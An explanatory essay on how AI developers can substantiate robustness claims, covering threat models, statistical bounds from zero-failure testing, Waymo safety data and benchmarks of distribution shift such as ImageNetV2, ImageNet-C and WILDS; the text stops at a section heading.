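# Robustness to Distribution Shift and Adversarial Examples: What an AI Developer Can Substantiate

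## What a robustness claim says and what would count against it

Robustness, in machine learning, is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those its developers used to build and test it. Machine learning systems get their behavior from examples, and a good score on test examples is mainly evidence of how the system will do on more examples of the same kind. In use, inputs may differ because conditions change without anyone intending harm, which researchers call distribution shift, or because someone searches for an input, called an adversarial example, that makes the system fail.

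A power cut in San Francisco is an everyday example of distribution shift. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity, and traffic signals went dark along major streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark signals and others stopped in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service. The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). But a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before crossing, and with so many signals out at once, the requests piled up and the responses came late. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock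 chiefly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

A distribution here describes how often each kind of input occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. It can occur without any new kind of input. In San Francisco, a rare input became common, and a procedure that could handle occasional requests could not handle a surge.

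An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a system fail. Spam is an everyday case. The sender can reword an advertisement until the spam filter classes it as ordinary mail, while still advertising the same product. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives spam as an example, along with malware that evades a detector and road signs that a self-driving car misreads.

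### Claims that evidence can bear on

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) is about how AI developers can support the claims they make about their systems. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. This standard is looser than formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues expected evidence to change the likelihood of most claims about AI, but seldom to make them certain. Their examples of claims that software methods could support include that a system is robust to "natural" distributional shifts, and even to adversarial examples.

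In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues judged that attackers were ahead of defenders on adversarial examples. The only defense that had survived several years of attempts to break it was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. Mathematical guarantees, called certificates, existed, but they found these typically approximate, meaningful only for a limited range of inputs, and often valid only around the data available during certification. Certificates without approximation took too much computation for all but the smallest real tasks. Work on attacks, defenses and certificates has continued since, so this assessment applies only to April 2020.

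### Rebuilding "our model is robust"

Brundage and colleagues also complained that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from what developers publish. "Our model is robust" is one such claim, because the developer can respond to any failure a critic finds by saying it lay outside what they meant.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) explain in *Beyond generalization* that robustness is a relation between something that stays stable and something that changes. Calling a coffee machine robust leaves most of that relation unstated. A usable claim has to specify what stays stable, what changes, over what range of changes, and within what tolerance.

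A robustness claim starts with the system and its version. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write that a claim can't be tested without a complete specification that gives every setting, and they think releasing the code and the trained model is perhaps the most useful thing a developer can do. The system's boundary also matters. Waymo's rule for dark signals is part of the car, but the backlog arose in the confirmation process around it, so a claim about the car's rule could have been true on December 20 while a claim about the taxi service was false.

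A robustness claim also includes operating conditions, which are the inputs, users and environment for which it is supposed to hold. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched certified ophthalmologists in training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because they had been taken in poor lighting. If the developer had claimed robustness only for photographs above a stated quality, the Thai result would not have contradicted the claim. But a clinic could have seen beforehand that its photographs fell below that quality.

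If the claim concerns attackers, it also needs a threat model, which is a statement of the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker under no restrictions could alter the network's internal numbers, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. If a developer claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack that exceeds 1.5 does not refute the claim, even if it changes each pixel only slightly, though it may reveal something useful about the system.

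Threat models usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input they allow. For images, the size of a change is often measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. In malware detection, for instance, attackers can change a program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage and escapes the detector. Carlini and colleagues defend the budgets because the limits are exact, and because a system that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

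Researchers follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and that only something easy to replace, like an encryption key, is secret. In the strictest version, white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing effort. They do not count one system as more robust than another merely because it takes ten seconds to fool instead of one.

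The property being claimed must be defined with the same care. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, define robustness as stability of the output, whether or not the output is right. They accept the odd consequence that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust. Anyone who wants correct answers must therefore claim accuracy as well, and Tibo and colleagues prove how the two combine. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, and disturbing an input changes the classifier's answer in 3% of cases and the true answer in 1%. The classifier can err on a disturbed input only if it was wrong on the original, its answer changed, or the true answer changed, so its accuracy on disturbed inputs is at least 95 − 3 − 1 = 91%. The definition should also specify how to count a refusal. The eye model left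 photographs ungraded, and a taxi that stops at a dark signal may avoid a collision but still block the street.

The remaining parts of a robustness claim are the required level and the confidence. The level is usually the share of inputs on which the property holds under a fixed budget, though a developer can also report the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. Confidence is how well the evidence supports the level. For example, 95 right answers out of 100 and 9,500 out of 10,000 both give 95%, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence for that figure.

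Here are complete claims for two invented products, a classifier that looks for Covid in chest X-rays and a general image classifier.

| Part of the claim | X-ray classifier, under distribution shift | Image classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, including its image-quality check | Version 3.0, with code and weights released |
| Conditions | Adults at hospitals with listed scanners; at most 3% of patients have SARS, a related disease | Photographs like those in a named collection; white-box attacker; ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
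| Property | Correct diagnosis; a refusal counts as an error | Correct label |
| Level | At least 95% of patients at every such hospital | At least 60% of photographs |
| Confidence | 99%, from a stated random sample at each hospital tested | 99% for the sampling of photographs; a list of the attacks tried |

The last cell is unavoidably awkward. We can estimate statistically how well a sample of photographs represents the rest, but nobody drew the tested attacks at random from all possible attacks, so we can't give a percentage for the untested ones.

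Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give a shorter example of a robustness claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. It specifies the property, the level and the threat model, but leaves the data and sample size to the surrounding paper. A claim this precise covers only a narrow property. Brundage and colleagues note that narrow properties are easier to verify, but that general ones, such as safety, tend to be of more interest to society. Inferring a general property from a narrow one takes a further argument, which engineers set out in an assurance case.

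### What one counterexample proves

Even complete claims differ in logical form, and the form decides what a single failure proves. Write f(x) for the system's answer to an input x, and y for the right answer. The simplest form is an average over a known distribution P:

Pr[ f(x) = y ] ≥ a, for (x, y) drawn from P

One wrong answer is almost no evidence against this kind of claim. If the claimed accuracy a is 95%, the claim allows for about 500 errors in 10,000 inputs. To refute it, a critic needs a random sample with more failures than the claimed rate can plausibly explain. A failure found by searching is even weaker evidence, because it does not show how often such inputs occur. Random sampling, however, misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

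A claim about distribution shift covers more than one distribution. For a set U of distributions around P, it reads:

for every Q in U: Pr[ f(x) = y ] ≥ a, for (x, y) drawn from Q

The counterexample to a claim about distribution shift is a whole distribution, such as the data from one hospital, one season or a city in a blackout. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a Covid detector that reliably tells Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it is right about 98% of patients without SARS and wrong about everyone with it. If 3% of patients have SARS, its accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97, or just over 95%. If 20% have it, accuracy drops to about 78%, even though the model still gives the same answer for any given X-ray.

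A single misdiagnosed SARS patient does not refute a claim about accuracy over a distribution. The hospital with 20% would refute a claim that covered it, but the claim in the table stops at 3%. A critic has to show that the distribution Q belongs to U and, from a sample, that accuracy under Q falls below a. A developer who never defines U can deny after every failure that Q belonged to it. If U is wide enough to include a distribution that consists of a single repeated input, the claim has to hold for that input individually.

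Claims about individual inputs have a third form. With D as the measure of change, the claim for a given x is:

for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

A single x′ within the budget that gets a different answer refutes the claim. This makes it far more demanding than a claim of stability on average. Tibo and colleagues consider, for each input x, the share of random disturbances within ε that leave the answer unchanged. Averaging that share over inputs gives one robustness score. Counting only the inputs where the share is exactly 100% gives another, which under mild conditions corresponds to "for every x′". A classifier that withstands 99.9% of random disturbances at every input scores 99.9% on the first measure and zero on the second.

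Published figures often nest one form inside another. They give the share of inputs drawn from P for which no x′ within ε causes an error:

Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x ] ≥ a, for (x, y) drawn from P

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes robustness claims by what would refute them. An empirical claim rests on test results, typically robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly after a given attack. One adversarial example cannot refute such a claim, because the figure already allows for failures. A robust accuracy of 90% means that the system misclassified one test input in ten under the attack, but it doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. A certified claim states that no change to a particular input within a given radius alters the prediction, so a single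 counterexample inside that radius refutes it.

If a program issued the false certificate based on a proof, such a counterexample shows that the proof or the program contains a mistake, so every other certificate from the same source becomes doubtful. Methods like randomized smoothing are an exception. Their certificates hold only with a stated high probability, so a rare failure need not mean that anything is wrong with the method.

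Robust accuracy can also overstate robustness. Carlini and colleagues explain that computing the worst case over every permitted x′ is usually intractable, so testers run attacks and count the inputs that survive. Apart from sampling error, this count can only overestimate how many inputs would survive every attack within the budget, because an attack may miss a successful x′. Tibo and colleagues therefore use a particular attack's success rate to estimate robustness, not to define it. Suppose a better attack within the same threat model lowers the share of survivors from 60% to 30%. The claim "at least 60% survive any attack within the budget" is then false, but "60% survived the attack we ran" is still true.

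### Likely conditions and motivated attackers

Vandenburgh uses an idea from the theory of knowledge to argue that a developer need not be evasive in claiming robustness only under conditions of their own choosing. Philosophers call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has an unsafe belief, because the same reading would have been wrong a minute later. Remote possibilities of error do not make a belief unsafe. Visitors to ordinary zoos know that they are looking at zebras, even though most of them would be fooled if someone disguised mules as zebras.

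A model needs to withstand the distribution shifts its users can expect in deployment, but it needs to withstand attacks only where they are sufficiently likely. Keeping attackers away from the inputs may work as well as hardening the model. For example, a hospital might protect its X-ray archive instead of hardening its classifier.

The word "likely" causes trouble because past frequencies aren't always a good guide to future inputs. They are at least a rough guide to the mix of patients at a hospital, but a poor guide to an attacker's inputs, because the attacker chooses them. A wording that defeats a spam filter might turn up by chance once in a billion messages, but a spammer who finds it can put it in every message. People can produce a milder version of this effect without attacking anything. Freiesleben and Grote describe a loan model that treated different groups fairly at first but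 stopped after a few months, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it.

Vandenburgh concedes part of this in a footnote, which says that robustness in the stronger sense may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are likely to be sophisticated. The examples are bot detection and facial recognition on social media, where bot operators and users have an interest in getting better at evasion. How far the objection applies in other cases depends on who can access the inputs and what they stand to gain. Spammers plainly have a financial motive, but Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that real attackers have much of one to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

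A developer can also misjudge what is likely when there is no attacker. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power failures, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks are also useful for assessing accidental failures, because if a powerful adversary tries to make a system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that chance will not make it fail either. But the evidence covers only the changes the adversary was allowed to make. A certificate for small pixel changes would not have helped Waymo's taxis, because a blackout is not a small change to the camera image of a working traffic light.

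## From a finite number of tests to a bound on the failure rate

The easiest robustness claim to support is about average performance when test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution and nobody is attacking the system. Even then, seeing no failures in testing doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It only limits how high the rate can plausibly be, and that limit depends on the number of tests.

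### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails on a random input. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of passes would be surprising. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the highest p they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

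This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

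The limit of 3/n means that if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would finish without a failure. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. Nor does it mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that would also depend on what the developer knew before testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these limits gives an even more pessimistic result, for instance when a developer adds the limits for ten components that each passed their own tests.

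### When 720 runs count as 72

Suppose a system passes all 720 runs, the number in one commissioned test of an AI system. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or about 0.42%. But if the runs are 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the repeats add no information, the developer has only 72 independent tests and the limit rises to about 4.1%.

Repeating a scenario adds no information if the scenario alone decides the outcome, as with a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeat can turn out differently, and the right bound generally lies between the one for 72 independent tests and the one for 720. We can't tell where it lies from clean results, because 720 passes look the same whether or not the repeats were informative. The cautious choice is 4.1%,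 which holds however strongly the repeats depend on one another, as long as the 72 scenarios are independent draws from the situations the system will meet.

The choice of bound also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the average over the 72 scenarios, and the model's random choices are independent between runs, the 0.42% bound is correct. For untested scenarios, the developer needs the 4.1% bound. For any single scenario on the list, ten runs without a failure bound the failure rate only at about 26%.

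Tests can also be correlated in less visible ways than repetition. Scenarios that one person wrote from one template may all miss the same weakness, and a simulator with a bug may hide the same failure in every run. According to the textbook *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A developer who changes the system after run 500 breaks the constant-probability condition. The new version has passed only 220 runs, which gives a limit of about 1.4%. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same tests until all of them pass can't use the formula, because the tests are no longer a random sample for the repaired system.

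### The cost of showing that failures are rare

To show that a failure rate is below p, a developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They took the death rate for human drivers as 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

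Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes even more miles, because the two rates are close and the fleet will have some deaths too. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND's figure for a 20% improvement was 5 billion miles, but criticizes the calculation for using a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

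Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the rear of a Waymo pulling into a parking lot, landed in front of another car, and died. One death, whoever was at fault, raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because the company's published comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

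Less rare outcomes take fewer miles. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. In three of the five areas Waymo had no such crash, so the rule of three applies directly:

| Area | Driverless miles, in millions | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
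|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction, but the strength of the evidence differs a lot. In Los Angeles the upper limit is well below the human rate. In Atlanta it is above that rate, and a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have recorded zero events there about 15% of the time. Austin is borderline. A two-sided 95% interval, which also allows for error in the other direction, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n after zero events, which would put Austin's limit slightly above the human rate.

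The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provides independent evidence about more common crashes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, their rate was 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

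Waymo's figures pool all of its software versions, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The figures are good evidence about the fleet's past average but weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo relies on a separate approval process for new releases.

Some systems have to meet much stricter limits than cars do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued in the early 1990s that statistical testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires. Aviation, for example, uses a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

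Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two shortcuts. One is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But different teams can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates because joint failures are too rare to observe.

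Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Whether testing is practical depends largely on the failure rate required. Three thousand independent tests are enough for a limit of one failure in a thousand, and many developers can run that many.

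### Ways to need fewer tests

Importance sampling concentrates the tests where failures are likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose low sun shines into a car's cameras on one drive in a thousand, and the car fails on 2% of those drives and on no others. Random driving would produce one failure every 50,000 drives on average. If the developer instead tests 1,000 drives into low sun, about 20 will fail, and multiplying that 2% by one in a thousand gives the overall rate. More generally, each failure gets a weight equal to the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

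The added assumption is that the developer knows those probabilities and that the tests include every condition in which the system fails. If the car also fails in fog and no test includes fog, the estimate will be too low, however many drives into the sun the developer runs.

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm tests the system in a simulator. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden turn. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for using improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find likely routes to failure. It can find failures in a few thousand runs that random testing would take millions to find. But the search produces a set of failures, without a failure rate. If it finds no failures in n tests, the developer still can't claim that the failure rate is below 3/n, because the tests were not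 drawn at random. The developer also has to assume that the simulator is realistic, that it assigns the right probabilities to disturbances, and that the search has not missed an easier route to failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that searching for bad behavior in language models can find cases too rare ever to come up in use, and can also miss others by searching the wrong kinds of input. They extrapolate from ordinary queries instead.

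Their method uses near misses, which a pass-or-fail test throws away. A language model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, p, for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the share S of queries scoring above ψ should roughly follow a straight line:

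log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they use the rise in score from the top 1% to the top 0.1% to forecast the score at the top 0.001%, which is about the highest score to expect among 100,000 queries.

To check the method, the researchers generated large sets of queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made forecasts from small subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

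A factor of ten is a wide margin if a release decision depends on whether a probability is 1% or 10%, and these forecasts come without a confidence level. They also assume that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested this on sets up to a thousand times larger than the samples, but a widely used product may receive billions of queries a day. Even over 100,000 queries, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer to each gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one.

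A developer can also count evidence from before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, on the grounds that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later decisions. If the earlier evidence counts as 1,000 clean tests, adding 72 new ones gives a limit of about 0.28%, compared with 4.1% from the new tests alone. Almost all of that improvement depends on the assumption that the earlier evidence, perhaps from a previous version, applies to the present system.

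### Changed conditions and chosen inputs

The 3/n limit no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose 7 of the 720 independent runs involved a dark traffic signal. Seven runs without a failure show only that the failure rate at dark signals is below about 35%. The overall limit of 0.42% still holds as long as dark signals remain that rare. In a blackout where every signal is dark, 35% is the lowest limit the developer can claim from those runs.

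A system can also leave its tested conditions by mistake. Understanding AI reports that a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No one could have estimated from Waymo's safety record on surface streets how often this car would cause a crash on a freeway.

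The limit also no longer holds when someone chooses the inputs. If a system's true failure rate is 0.42%, a person who tries 720 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker can then reuse the input that caused it, as the spammer reuses a wording that gets past the filter, and can also use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt, and they leave open how accurate their forecasts would be for attackers who do.

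## Testing accuracy on data from new conditions

The limits in the previous section no longer hold at a new hospital or in a new season. To support a claim about either, a developer needs inputs from those conditions and the correct answers, called labels. Researchers call a system's accuracy on data like its training data in-distribution accuracy, and its accuracy on other data out-of-distribution accuracy.

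### Four kinds of shift

The inputs can change while the right answer to each stays the same. For example, hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so a tumor detector may receive slides in colors that were rare in its training data, but the same cells still count as a tumor.

Class frequencies can change too. Suppose an alarm goes off for 60% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. About 31% of alarms are correct where 7% of patients have the disease, but only about 11% are correct where 2% have it. A developer can calculate this effect in advance if the 60% and 10% rates are the same everywhere.

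A change in the relation between input and label is harder to notice, because the inputs can look ordinary and the change shows only in their labels. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous, so an unmarked lesion in the training photographs was probably harmless. In a clinic that runs the model before a doctor has looked, no lesions are marked yet, so an unmarked lesion is more likely to be cancerous than it was in the training photographs.

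Finally, the mix of subgroups can change, like the share of SARS patients in the Covid example, or new subgroups can appear. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions:

P = Σ q_d · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the data. The shares of familiar domains may change, or the new data may include a domain that was absent from training. One of their models classified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

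A move to a new hospital can involve all four at once.

### Building test sets that differ

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second test set, ImageNetV2, that differed as little as possible from the original. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, from about the same period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was still roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

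With 10,000 photographs, chance explains a difference of only about one point. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the newest models should have gained less and less on the new photographs if the cause was years of tuning to the old set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. They showed how easily that can happen by assembling three versions of the new set, all correctly labeled, which differed in how many workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between versions, and on the easiest it was 2 points higher than on the original test set. A claim that describes operating conditions as "new photographs from the same source" therefore also has to specify how the photographs were selected.

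A cheaper way to create a shift is to alter existing photographs with a program, which preserves the labels and lets the tester control the strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for ImageNet. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and compression, each at five strengths. For each kind c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five strengths s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

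CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The model's score is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many on corrupted ones, so it lost much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much the corruptions raised each network's error rate, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets.

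ImageNet-C can be too harsh as well as too artificial. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that such tests often underestimate robustness because they assume the model has no information about a corruption, even when it has already encountered it many times. For example, a camera system could adjust to fog after an hour in it.

Koh and colleagues turned to shifts that occur in practice. Their WILDS collection has ten datasets, and these are five of the results for models with standard training:

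| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue | A hospital absent from training | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Fields on another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
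| Completing code | Repositories absent from training | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops, so these drops show how bad a shift can be but can't be used to estimate how often shifts are that bad. They also list datasets on which performance did not fall appreciably, including driving scenes from different locations and reviews by different users.

The choice of comparison score also affects the measured gap. Koh and colleagues trained the wheat model on photographs from Europe and tested it on photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to find even for a model trained on photographs from that region. Comparing European with North American scores would mix that difficulty with the effect of the shift. They therefore trained a second model on photographs from both places and tested both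 models on the North American ones. The 13.7-point gap is the difference between those two models' scores.

They also tried three training methods designed for distribution shifts. These clearly helped only on toxic comments, where the best one raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%.

### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

A model may do well in new conditions simply because it is a better model everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure called effective robustness. They plot standard models' accuracy on the ordinary test set against their accuracy on the shifted one and fit a curve, β. For a model f with ordinary accuracy acc₁ and shifted accuracy acc₂, effective robustness is

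ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Recht and colleagues' results give a simple version of β for ImageNetV2: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. A model with 80% accuracy on the old test should therefore get 68.6% on the new one, and if it does, its effective robustness is zero. A second model with 75% on the old test should get about 63%, so if it gets 66%, its effective robustness is about 3 points. But the first model is still right more often on the new photographs, so it is the better choice for a customer who cares only about those.

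Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training gave models an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between neighboring video frames. But the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without adversarial training.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, covering both natural and artificial shifts. Robustness to artificial shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore evidence that a model can handle corruptions such as blur and simulated snow, but only weak evidence that it can handle photographs from a new source. Training on larger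 and more diverse data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but one network trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. On many shifts, a model's in-distribution accuracy very closely predicted its out-of-distribution accuracy. After the researchers rescaled both accuracies with a probit transformation, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

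Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise, without offering it as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

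Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit transformation inverts Φ, so the transformed accuracy rises linearly with skill, s. A harder test set has a different μ and σ, but its transformed accuracy is also linear in s, so plotting the two transformed accuracies against each other gives a straight line.

This sketch assumes that a single number describes how good a model is. When models with the same score have learned different things, the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift can fail. In the tumor data from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The correlation was also weak for some artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined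 with irrelevant features, can reverse the correlation, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift.

A developer who has no labels from the new conditions can't directly check whether accuracy in the old and new conditions follows a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers an indirect check, based on how often pairs of models give the same answer. On the eight datasets tested, agreement in old and new conditions followed a line when accuracy did, and only then. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement ranked models' performance well on two other shifts, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. A good ranking helps a developer choose between models, but it does not establish that the chosen model is 95% accurate.

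Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a set of neural networks that learned an inverse-square function over a limited range. Beyond that range, their predictions agreed closely but were all badly wrong, because networks of this type extrapolate in a straight line, and these all did so in the same direction.

### The same score from different models

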